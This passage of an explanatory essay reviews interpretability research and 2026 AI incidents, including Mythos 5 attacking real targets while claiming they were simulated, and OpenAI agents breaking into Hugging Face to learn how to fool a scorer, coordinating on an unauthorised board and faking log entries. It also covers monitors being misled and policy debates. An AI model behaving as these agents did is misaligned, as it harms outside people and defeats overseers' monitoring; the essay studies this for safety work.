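Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of the four incidents, initially lasting eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. In a separate review in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the company's August risk report using only that document. They describe the review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto or redact it, but made no redactions. Anthropic has also published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can examine the model's reasoning but not its activations.

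Closer outside evidence comes from another incident involving Mythos 5, which the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August. This time the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Researchers at the institute then recreated the evaluation in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often called its targets simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

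This finding supports the most important result of Anthropic's resampling, that Mythos 5 may acknowledge possible harm and go ahead anyway. The institute's researchers based their finding on the model's behaviour and written reasoning, and found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend that evaluators treat harmful actions as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says it is in a simulation.

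### The attack on Hugging Face

In OpenAI's July 2026 incident, the agents' written reasoning was much more revealing. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the attack mainly to an internal research prototype not intended for release. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the full chains of thought, and a copy of an unauthorised message board where the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

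*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. They soon worked out how to generate the answers by another route, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's scorer did not read transcripts, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

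A log of the agents' actions would have recorded the break-in but left its purpose very hard to guess. The chains of thought showed the motive and the mistaken belief behind it. They also showed that the agents knew their actions were unethical and out of scope.

The written record was still imperfect. At least 96 transcripts contained actions that agents had faked while testing ways to tamper with their logs, although the fakes the investigators found were all small and obvious. The agents made little effort to falsify their reasoning, but a more cautious model might have done so. Because there was so much text, Wijk and colleagues depended on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to read most of it. Sol made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was analysing.

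The investigators could not query the prototype, so they could not resample it as Anthropic had resampled Mythos 5, or produce activations for an NLA to read. Text is more likely to remain available after an incident than access to the model is.

Anthropic later tested one possible cause of such behaviour with a simplified simulation of the attack. None of its eight production models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in scoring did in 38 per cent of runs. Researchers could therefore show, without looking inside the model, that training of this kind can produce a similar attack, though this doesn't establish what went wrong at OpenAI.

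### From diagnosis to warning

Mythos 5 went through one of the most extensive white-box audits on record before its release, but Anthropic says its pre-release auditing gave no warning of misalignment this severe. The company had seen milder cases. In a simulated business, Fable 5, which is the same model with stronger safeguards, called price-fixing unethical and then reasoned its way into doing it.

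The main gap was in the situations the auditors tried. Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that had no solution within the rules and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. White-box tools can't fill such a gap by themselves, because a model produces activations only for the text it is given.

Once Anthropic knew what to look for, behavioural tests detected the problem easily. In a simulated exercise modelled on the incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 and 33 per cent. These rates may not carry over to real use, since an automated tester was trying to provoke misconduct and the models correctly thought they were in a simulation. Anthropic now includes such exercises in its standard pre-release testing.

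Anthropic had less success finding a cause in training. It found no single root cause for the biased reasoning, but one decision probably made it worse. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of them with tasks that reward a model for accepting a legitimate obstacle instead of getting round it. Staff found the version without these tasks much more usable, and the company released it. In a later experiment, a version trained on a wider set of such tasks averaged about 2.8 on a 10-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. As with emergent misalignment, the repair was more training of the right kind, and researchers judged it by the model's behaviour.

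Live monitoring might have stopped the incidents without explaining them. Anthropic's classifiers for cyber misuse include probes, and these flagged more than 40 per cent of the turns in each of the three transcripts it studied in depth. But the exercises consisted of hacking, so many of the alarms came before the models had reached the internet. The company leaves these classifiers off in security evaluations for that reason. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes other monitors it has since added, which halt a run if a model probes the limits of its test environment or unexpectedly gets online.

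More worryingly, a monitor that read the chain of thought flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because it also accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50 per cent. With the internal research model, however, the monitor caught the incident only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it. Removing the reasoning from every transcript would therefore improve detection in the first case but prevent it in the second.

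A signal from the activations could be valuable here if it showed that a model was representing its target as real while writing that it was simulated. The NLA readings of Mythos 5 are a first hint that such a signal exists. To use it as a warning, developers would need to know how often it appears when the model really is in a simulation, and Anthropic's recreated exercises would be a good place to measure that.

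## Weighing what the record says about the years ahead

People who agree on most of this record still disagree about what to expect from interpretability. It helps to separate three questions: whether the research is good science, whether it makes models safer now, and whether it could ever assure us that a model is safe. Several of the researchers below think the tools are useful but doubt they will ever provide that assurance.

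### Whether models are too complex to explain

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that a large model is unlikely to have a short explanation. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can keep perhaps a paragraph in mind, less than a kilobyte, so the explanation would have to be about a billion times smaller than the model. If a summary that short could capture what the model does, developers could presumably have built a much smaller model in the first place. Any such summary therefore omits things, and these will tend to be the unusual cases that no simple rule covers, which are often the dangerous ones.

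This is a good argument against trying to explain a whole model in a paragraph, but diagnosing one failure doesn't require that. One sentence can describe a model's route from Dallas through Texas to Austin, and researchers confirmed that route by replacing Texas with California. A short summary can't establish that a model is safe, however, because the flaw could be in whatever the summary omits.

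Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from history. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier, barely changed when researchers set some of the classifier's layers to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern until researchers tried a different collection of sentences. DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components involved in one task in a 70-billion-parameter model, and those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the field's returns have been "roughly nonexistent" and that it should get fewer resources.

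That history is a fair reason for caution about the next promising technique, but it doesn't show that every later technique will fail. The persona features and NLAs that appeared after the article have held up better than saliency maps did. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which is less of a break with the field than their title suggests. Researchers look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, then amplify or suppress them. This closely resembles probing and steering, which have some of the best practical results in the record. Hendrycks mainly objects to attempts to explain models from their smallest parts upwards. He has worked on representation engineering himself, so he isn't a neutral judge of it.

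Christopher Potts's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) addresses such objections one at a time. Potts, a Stanford interpretability researcher, wrote it for a meeting that Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire organised. He argues that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on. He is right that networks are easier to access, but people designed only the training process, not the mechanisms it produced. A reader of Nanda's 2025 post who had worked in neuroscience doubted that easier experiments would remove the basic problems that hold that field back.

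Potts rejects the complaint that analysis leads nowhere, replying that it has often led to better models. In 2013, for example, two researchers used a new method of explaining image classifiers to design one that beat its rivals. But a more accurate classifier isn't necessarily safer, and Potts largely agrees with the sceptics about safety, where he wrote that he still had no success story to point to. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, traced the causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing its training and its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit or a feature at any stage.

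The closest thing to one since then may be the wrong-language fault in Claude Opus 4.6, which researchers traced with help from an NLA, but it was a much smaller problem than GPT-4o's.

### The return to single neurons

In late 2026 several researchers challenged the belief that many neurons do several unrelated jobs, which had made models look very hard to explain and had led much of the field to stop studying individual neurons. One famous neuron, in an image classifier called InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, known as superposition, was that a network has more concepts than neurons, so it packs unrelated concepts together. SAEs were based on this idea.

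In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition, some of which he had helped to find. When Cammarata first studied InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense. In a version retrained with more modern design features, but the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of them did.

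For language models, Cammarata has preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. They count a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

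Cammarata thinks that many neurons look incoherent because they developed in small steps. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had unrelated functions. A stricter judge might count two functions here where Cammarata counts one, and Cammarata acknowledges that the 90 per cent figure depends on such choices and on how far to include weak activations.

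Two other teams studied how neurons affect a model's output, with broadly similar results. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the specialised parts of another Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied, and a second model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire on a passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time, though the comparison was with random text, most of which presumably had nothing to do with the neuron. They accept that some neurons have several meanings.

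*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) came out of an Anthropic fellowship programme. It describes a neuron that pushes the model towards the word "John", for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. The passages that activate this neuron appear unrelated, but its effect on the output is simple. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. Making a model get a fact wrong still usually required changing many neurons, although most of them represented related concepts.

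A model can be hard to understand even if each of its parts is readable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its prediction error from rising by more than 2.9 per cent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token. The number also rose with size in the other three families of conventional models tested.

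These results support part of what Hendrycks and Hiscott say about complexity. Nobody can read 286,000 descriptions for each token, even if all of them are accurate. But a circuit for one narrow behaviour can be far smaller. In late 2025, researchers at the AI research organisation Transluce found that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's subject-verb agreement. They also found small groups of neurons for the steps in questions like the Dallas one. The new work on neurons may therefore make particular behaviours easier to explain while leaving the whole model too large for anyone to check by hand. Inneratom-ai hasn't yet tested the 90 per cent claim, but plans to.

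### Whether the explanations are good science

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had made many comparisons without correcting for the chance that some would look significant by luck. The experiment is a warning for anyone who hopes for an MRI of AI. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

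This doesn't make every explanation of a trained model wrong, but it means plausibility is very weak evidence. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, state how uncertain it is, and test it against specific alternatives. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, are more optimistic. They argue that networks contain explanations that people can extract and understand, but they also include falsifiability in their definition of the field. By that standard, swapping Texas for California was good science, because the experiment could have failed.

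*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), by a forum contributor writing as testingthewaters, proposes a harder test for the neuron results. An explanation should predict what a model will do in an unfamiliar situation better than a person could from reading the prompt. It suggests trying jailbreaks, nonsense text and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. This is the right test for safety work. Anthropic's auditors failed to anticipate the break-ins by Mythos 5 because they had never tried that kind of situation, and an explanation that works only on familiar text would not have helped them.

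### DeepMind's change of strategy

Whether interpretability helps now depends partly on what else researchers could have used. A long 2023 critique on an AI safety forum argued that whatever people wanted to achieve with interpretability, they could probably achieve better without it. Researchers mostly used interpretability to explain phenomena that ordinary testing had already revealed.

The critic later took some of this back, conceding that SAEs had worked surprisingly well, that probes had caught sleeper agents, and that audits for deception no longer seemed out of reach. The critic still couldn't name a mechanistic technique that beat ordinary methods at a practical task on a realistic model. As a blanket claim, that complaint now looks too strong. Agents using an NLA found a planted motive that they rarely found with other tools, and NLAs and similar tools have detected models suspecting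 that they were being tested, which the models seldom said.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached some of the same conclusions after its own disappointments. In March 2025 it cut back its work on SAEs, and in December it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, explained why in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025).

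One reason was that the team had been measuring the wrong thing. It spent the first half of 2024 trying to make SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer active features. Nanda said he hadn't learned much from this, because nobody knew how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. The team learned more once it tested SAEs on specific tasks, such as recognising harmful requests, where they performed worse than a simple probe.

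Another reason was that models had become capable enough to show problems that researchers had only imagined, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests. Simple steering reduced this recognition, and sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on using them to find cleaner concepts. DeepMind's researchers concluded that useful results had come from a very incomplete understanding of models, and they didn't expect a complete account soon.

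The team now begins with what it calls a North Star, a goal that matters for advanced AI, such as making future models believe that they are not being tested. It then chooses a proxy task that it can attempt today and asks whether success on the task would convince it that it was closer to the goal. A lie detector that catches only admissions like "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a badly chosen benchmark and still miss strategic deception. Researchers may also follow their curiosity, but the team tries to check after about two weeks whether the work has produced anything testable.

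The Sonnet 4.5 case is good evidence that partial understanding can be useful, but weaker evidence for this way of choosing projects. It came from Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which tends to explore a puzzling behaviour freely until it understands it. According to DeepMind's researchers, Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly useful during the research. They regard his team as unusually good at open-ended work and doubt that most researchers should work as freely.

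The steering method has also since worked less well. In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5, steering with a direction for recognising tests had no more effect than steering with the control directions. If simple methods stop working on newer models, a pragmatic team will have to find replacements more often than one would expect from its first successes.

Nanda said in his talk that SAEs are better at suggesting unexpected explanations than at detecting or changing a known concept. Individual neurons seem to follow a similar pattern. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and steer models about as well as trained methods. But neurons did help an auditor find hidden behaviours.

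Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to examine "unlearning", training that is supposed to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide knowledge about cyberattacks instead of deleting it. A developer who relied on a low test score could wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone. Persistent attempts to extract the knowledge might also reveal that it was still there, but they wouldn't show how the training had hidden it.

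### What a focus on immediate tasks could miss

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post, argues against this strategy. Research can improve our understanding of a model or improve a measurable result, such as how often a monitor catches deception. A project that uses activations takes extra work, but a pragmatic team will compare it with black-box methods that don't require that work. The projects that survive are the ones that beat those methods, and they may not be the ones that taught researchers the most. The blogger fears that a better score will eventually become the only kind of progress anyone recognises.

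The blogger's example is the NLA. Nobody can tell which part of an activation led an NLA to write a particular sentence, and it can describe reasoning that never took place. The blogger thinks NLAs may therefore fail in the long run both as explanations and as safety tools. The criticism of them as explanations is fair, since an NLA uses one poorly understood model to describe another. But it is too early to say that they fail as tools, given how much they helped agents in Anthropic's auditing game.

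DeepMind's researchers have a good answer to part of this problem, which is that a proxy task can itself test understanding. For example, it can require a researcher to predict how a particular change to the activations will alter a model's behaviour. The auditing game is similar, because investigators have to work out a model's objective. Neither test requires interpretability to outperform a monitor that is cheap to run at the monitor's own task.

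The danger is greater for ideas that need years of work before they can pass any test. Researchers who judged neurons only as detectors would probably abandon them for trained classifiers, although neurons may turn out to be a better starting point for understanding a model. But researchers can also spend a long time improving a measure of understanding without understanding much more, as DeepMind's months of work on SAE reconstruction showed.

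How to divide the effort depends partly on when very powerful AI arrives. DeepMind's researchers think it could arrive fairly soon and that the first dangerous systems will probably resemble today's language models. Both views favour work on present problems. The researchers admit that someone who expects a very different kind of AI has more reason to prefer basic science, though it is hard to know which findings would carry over. Members of the team disagree about how much curiosity-driven work the field needs.

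### Whether interpretability could ever provide assurance

Nanda used to believe that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, and perhaps the only one. He rejected both views in May 2025 in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, shortly after Amodei published his essay on the urgency of interpretability. Nanda first presented the post as a reply to a claim he attributed to Amodei, that interpretability was the only reliable way to detect deception in advanced AI, but corrected this after a closer reading showed that Amodei had not explicitly said so. Amodei's forecast that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems is nevertheless more optimistic than Nanda's view.

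Nanda objects mainly to a double standard. People who favour interpretability rightly point out that a deceptive model could behave perfectly in every test, but they don't examine their own tools as strictly. Those tools make errors, miss features, and produce labels that people misread. Nanda suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he doesn't expect either interpretability or black-box testing to achieve that for AI much more intelligent than people.

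He therefore recommends using both, along with techniques such as questioning many copies of a model separately and looking for inconsistencies. Suppose a developer has three safeguards that each catch 90 per cent of dangerous plans. If they miss different things independently, only one plan in 1,000 gets past all three. But a model clever enough to fool one safeguard may be more likely to fool the others, and if they all miss the same plans, one in ten still gets through. So interpretability may be valuable as one layer of defence even if it is no more accurate than the others, but nobody can promise that the three together will catch 99.9 per cent of dangerous plans without knowing how often they miss the same ones.

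Nanda once hoped for more from interpretability, but he is not pessimistic about it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, he described moving from seeing a low chance of enormous success to seeing a high chance of moderate success. Even partial understanding could help with testing, monitoring and investigating incidents.

Some readers of Nanda's post thought assurance might not require complete understanding. One suggested that if researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only that part and leave out anything hidden in the rest. Another replied that existing explanations cover far less than that, even for the tiny parts of models they address. A reconstruction might also carry over harmful behaviour in details nobody had noticed.

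Interpretability methods still cover very little of a model's internal activity. In 2026, Anthropic introduced the J-lens, a method for reading words that Claude is disposed to say. Viswanath, an interpretability researcher, quotes Anthropic's paper on the method, which reports that the patterns the J-lens reads account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. Viswanath then experimented on an open model and reports that activity outside those patterns also influences what a model does, even when the model denies it.

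Another reader proposed a different shortcut, based on the idea that nearly safe models will either hide their faults and pass them on to their successors or help people make each new model safer. Interpretability would then only have to show whether deception was high and rising or low and falling, which is much easier than finding every dangerous mechanism. But the incidents of 2026 don't fit this division very well. Anthropic found biased reasoning and recklessness in Mythos 5, but only weak signs that it was hiding anything. A falling measure of deception could have reassured people while these problems got worse.

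The best reason to think that assurance might become possible is that AI could do much of the research. Nanda leaves this out of his forecast because he can't predict what huge numbers of capable AIs might discover. Agents already write the neuron descriptions at Goodfire, and they could in principle examine all 286,000 neurons that a large model needs for one token. But people would then have to trust the agents' conclusions, and AI investigators have already adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying, as OpenAI's model did when it helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face.

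Existing auditing methods are under strain, and Anthropic's Evan Hubinger warned in September 2026 that auditing would need new ones. Potts had reached a similar position a year earlier, when he considered what he would do if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk. He would rely on a massive amount of adversarial behavioural testing in the near term and invest seriously in interpretability for when those tests began to fail. Hubinger's warning suggests that they may begin to fail soon, which makes better white-box tools more valuable but is no evidence that the tools will be ready.

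## Tracing the effect on regulation

People who advise governments have used interpretability to support three different positions. Some have claimed that it has already solved the black-box problem, which would remove one reason for regulating AI. Others expect it to mature if governments fund it or give researchers more time. Amodei also argues that it is too undeveloped for laws to mandate, and that they should instead require companies to disclose their safety practices.

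Mentions of interpretability are easy to find in policy documents, but evidence that it changed a rule is scarce. A mention in a law or plan shows only that the idea reached the people who wrote it. Evidence of an effect would be a draft that changed in response, testimony that lawmakers relied on, or an explanation from one of the writers.

### The claim that the problem was solved

In November 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz sent President Biden a statement defending open-source AI. The firm noted that people who want safety rules often call AI models black boxes, and claimed that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". It later repeated the claim in evidence to a House of Lords committee studying large language models. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, made the same claim at a US Senate forum.

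The firm did not identify these advancements. The best candidate is probably Anthropic's work on SAEs from October 2023, which found features in a one-layer model far smaller than any commercial chatbot. The firm also said the advancements ensured the integrity of open-source models. This wouldn't follow even if the black-box problem had been solved. Understanding a model might help its developer remove a dangerous flaw, but it wouldn't stop someone who downloads the model from misusing it.

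*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the advocacy site If Anyone Builds It, which warns about superhuman AI, collects the reactions. Nanda wrote that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known the statement was false, and that it was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". Gao, then at OpenAI, said in 2024 that it was accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work. Casado acknowledged, when pressed, that the claim wasn't true. The programmer John Carmack had signed the statement, as had Meta's Yann LeCun, the economist Tyler Cowen and others. Carmack said he "hadn't proofread" it and called the sentence "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". According to the page, neither the firm nor any signatory is known to have corrected the record with either government.

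Researchers who discussed the episode online disagreed about who was to blame. One critic argued that confident announcements about SAEs contribute to officials' belief that interpretability is solved, and wanted researchers to word their results so that they would be harder to misuse. Others replied that Anthropic's team had been clear about how much remained to be done. One of them thought the firm that had told governments interpretability was solved knew the claim was false.

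The dates count against part of the critic's argument. The discussion followed Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet, which appeared in May 2024, about six months after the statement to Biden. Earlier publicity could have misled the firm, but no direct evidence shows that it did, and Carmack's explanation suggests carelessness. Without a record of how the firm drafted the sentence, we can't tell whether it misread a real result or just found the claim convenient.

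Any effect on policy is also hard to find. The black-box claim was a small part of Andreessen Horowitz's case. Its *written evidence on Large Language Models* also argues that academics can't afford to build such models and need open ones, and that overbearing regulation would hand leadership in AI to China. The Lords committee doesn't seem to have accepted that anyone had opened the black box. UK Parliament's *AI large language models have started a global discussion* (2024), which summarises the committee's findings, still reports a worry that people are building machines that will "exceed our understanding and control".

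The committee was sympathetic to open-source AI, but for other reasons. techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released* reports that the committee wanted the government to review the security implications of open and closed models quickly, and to ensure that new rules supported competition. Computer Weekly's *Conservative peer urges government not to limit open source AI* reports that the committee's chair, Tina Stowell, later warned against policies that would limit open-source development or exclude smaller companies. Andreessen Horowitz wanted much the same thing, so its evidence may have helped, but the committee could have reached this view even if it believed that nobody understands the models.

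The US government later moved towards lighter AI regulation. In January 2025 President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, and in July the administration published its AI Action Plan, which criticises "onerous" regulation. The same plan says that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood", so the administration evidently favoured light regulation without believing that interpretability had succeeded.

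### The Action Plan and the case for funding

AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy of the plan, includes a short passage on interpretability. It says that technologists understand in general how language models work but often can't explain a particular output. This makes the models hard to predict, and so hard to use in defence and other settings where lives are at stake. The plan therefore recommends a research programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. It also calls for interpretability to be a priority in the government's next national plan for AI research, and for a hackathon in which academics test AI systems for weaknesses.

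The plan is careful about the limits of interpretability, making the benefits depend on "fundamental breakthroughs" without predicting when they will come. It treats interpretability mainly as a way to make AI usable by the military, and the passage imposes no duty on AI companies.

Commentators disagreed about how the plan treats interpretability. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* treats a call for "major investment" in interpretability, control and robustness as central to the plan, although that passage specifies no amount and is one of dozens of headings. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, instead lists interpretability among the areas where the plan leaves gaps. As evidence that even developers don't understand their models, it quotes a line about black boxes from a 2024 Anthropic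 blog post. That post announced a "significant advance" in understanding the models, so it can be cited in support of either optimism or alarm.

The plan is also the only document here whose drafting someone involved has described at length. Dean Ball, then an adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, was in charge of the draft for most of the process. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, he explains that when comments from different agencies conflicted, the person in charge of the draft decided between them. His reasons therefore matter more than most people's.

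Ball gave some of them in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, a podcast interview recorded shortly after he left. He said that when he asked OpenAI's o3 model about AI policy, it recognized that its user had worked on the subject at the White House. He wanted to know how this affected its answers, and said nobody understood this very well. He considered the question deeply important for the military and said it was why he expected DARPA to invest heavily.

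This is fairly good evidence that concern about poor understanding, rather than confidence in recent breakthroughs, motivated the passage. But it is a recollection, and Ball doesn't identify a draft or an outside proposal that changed his mind. He also advises anyone taking a government policy job to arrive with their ideas nearly complete, because they won't have time to develop them there. He published his own recommendations soon after the 2024 election, so he may have favoured this research before he read any submissions to the plan.

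### What researchers asked for

One of those submissions, *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, came from four interpretability and AI safety researchers (Bau, McGrath and colleagues, 2025). They told the government in March 2025 that human understanding of superhuman AI was "both achievable and essential", and wrote that with the right tools "no cognitive mystery is beyond reach".

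Their main argument is that researchers can inspect every calculation inside an AI system, which they could never do with a smarter human opponent. Researchers can read all the numbers, but that doesn't mean people will be able to understand them all. The two examples are real scientific achievements, but neither shows that anyone can find a hidden flaw in a language model. In one, researchers extracted new concepts from AlphaZero, an AI system that plays chess, and taught them to grandmasters. In the other, a different group found tens of thousands of features in a model of biology.

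Bau and colleagues acknowledge that the techniques behind these results are early, and that interpretability will take years more innovation than training AI. But the optimistic sentences are much easier to quote. The researchers also had an interest in the outcome. David Bau directs the National Deep Inference Fabric, for which they requested sustained funding, and Tom McGrath co-founded Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools.

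They pointed out that American companies mostly keep their models' internals private, so research on how reasoning models work had concentrated on DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The Fabric lets outsiders run experiments on a model's activations without copying its parameters. Wider access of this kind would help with Claude, since outsiders can read Anthropic's findings but can't repeat the analysis.

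The Federation of American Scientists' memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends making interpretability a strategic priority in the national AI research plan. The White House budget office could then tell agencies to follow that priority in their budget requests, and Congress would decide what to fund. The memo also suggests agreements under which agencies, AI companies and interpretability organisations would attack systems meant for high-stakes use, then study the weaknesses they found. Finally, it recommends that agencies favour more interpretable systems when they buy AI, by counting a lack of understanding of a system against it.

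The purchasing proposal would require agencies to rank systems by how well people understand them, and the memo admits that nobody has a way to do this. It suggests that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) could start to develop measures, but says this might be premature. A poor measure could do harm. If agencies rewarded companies for the number of features they had labelled, for example, a company could win a contract without knowing any more about how its system would fail.

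The Federation of American Scientists is otherwise fairly open about the limits of interpretability. It cites Hendrycks and Hiscott's criticism of the field, says that a safety strategy needs many other components, and warns that research may not lead to the desired results. It mostly writes that interpretability "could" help, for instance by blocking jailbreaks or by removing hazardous knowledge with less damage to a model's other abilities.

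The memo is less careful with forecasts. It says that "AI companies project" it could take 5 to 10 years to understand models reliably, but its only source is an essay in which Amodei made a personal bet on that timescale. The memo therefore presents one chief executive's opinion as the industry's view. It then contrasts that estimate with a forecast that human-level AI could arrive by 2027 to argue that the government must act now. Officials who read only the memo could not tell how little support the 5-to-10-year estimate has.

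The table compares the two sets of requests with the Action Plan's passage on interpretability.

| Request | Made by | In the plan's interpretability passage |
|---|---|---|
| Priority in the national AI research plan | Federation of American Scientists | Yes |
| Sustained funding for the National Deep Inference Fabric | Bau and colleagues | Not named; a DARPA programme instead |
| A NIST group on interpretability standards | Bau and colleagues | No |
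| Computing reserved for interpretability research | Bau and colleagues | No, though another passage offers researchers more computing in general |
| Agreements to test high-stakes systems and study their flaws | Federation of American Scientists | No, but academics would test systems in a hackathon |
| A preference for interpretable AI in government purchasing | Federation of American Scientists | No; another passage asks for models free from ideological bias |

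The plan adopted the broad idea but few of the specific requests. If it had named the Fabric or the standards group, that would have been good evidence that the researchers' submission shaped it. The one close match is weak evidence because the request was not new. The memo notes that the National Security Commission on AI recommended more federal spending on interpretability in 2021, and that the government's 2019 research plan contained similar ideas. Both came before the results on large language models that produced the recent optimism, so those results can't have been the origin of the idea, though they may have sustained interest in it or made it more urgent.

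### Export controls as a way to buy time

Amodei proposes restricting sales of advanced chips to China as a different way to give interpretability time to mature. He argues that the restrictions could give the United States and its allies a lead of one or two years in AI. They could then use part of this lead to wait until interpretability was better developed before building the most powerful systems. Without the restrictions, he expects the two countries to reach powerful AI together, and thinks that neither would then risk slowing down.

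The argument depends on three steps, and each could fail. The controls have to work well enough to produce the lead. American developers then have to give up some of that lead, although they compete with each other and chip controls don't require them to wait. Finally, interpretability has to advance far enough during the pause.

That last step looks doubtful by Amodei's own dates. He thought powerful AI was possible by 2026 or 2027 and expected a reliable MRI in 2030 at the earliest, so a two-year pause wouldn't close the gap of at least three years. But 2026 or 2027 was only the earliest date for powerful AI that he considered likely enough to mention, and a short pause might be enough if Anthropic met its 2027 goal for detecting most model problems. So the plan works best if interpretability is already close to success, which nobody has shown.

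There is no sign that this argument changed policy. The United States introduced broad controls on advanced chips in October 2022, two and a half years before the essay. Amodei says he had long supported them because he wants democracies to stay ahead of autocracies, and he describes the extra time they might give interpretability research as an additional benefit. A government could adopt every control he wanted without considering that benefit.

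The best-known recent use of export controls affected Amodei's own company, Anthropic. According to the Center for American Progress, a policy institute, the Trump administration applied them to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026, forcing the company to withdraw them from public access. These controls restricted finished American models rather than China's supply of chips, so they aren't a test of the buffer Amodei proposed.

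### What the rules ask for

Amodei proposed disclosure rather than a mandate. Anthropic had already suggested disclosure to a California task force. He thought it would let companies learn from each other and let the public see which ones were behaving responsibly.

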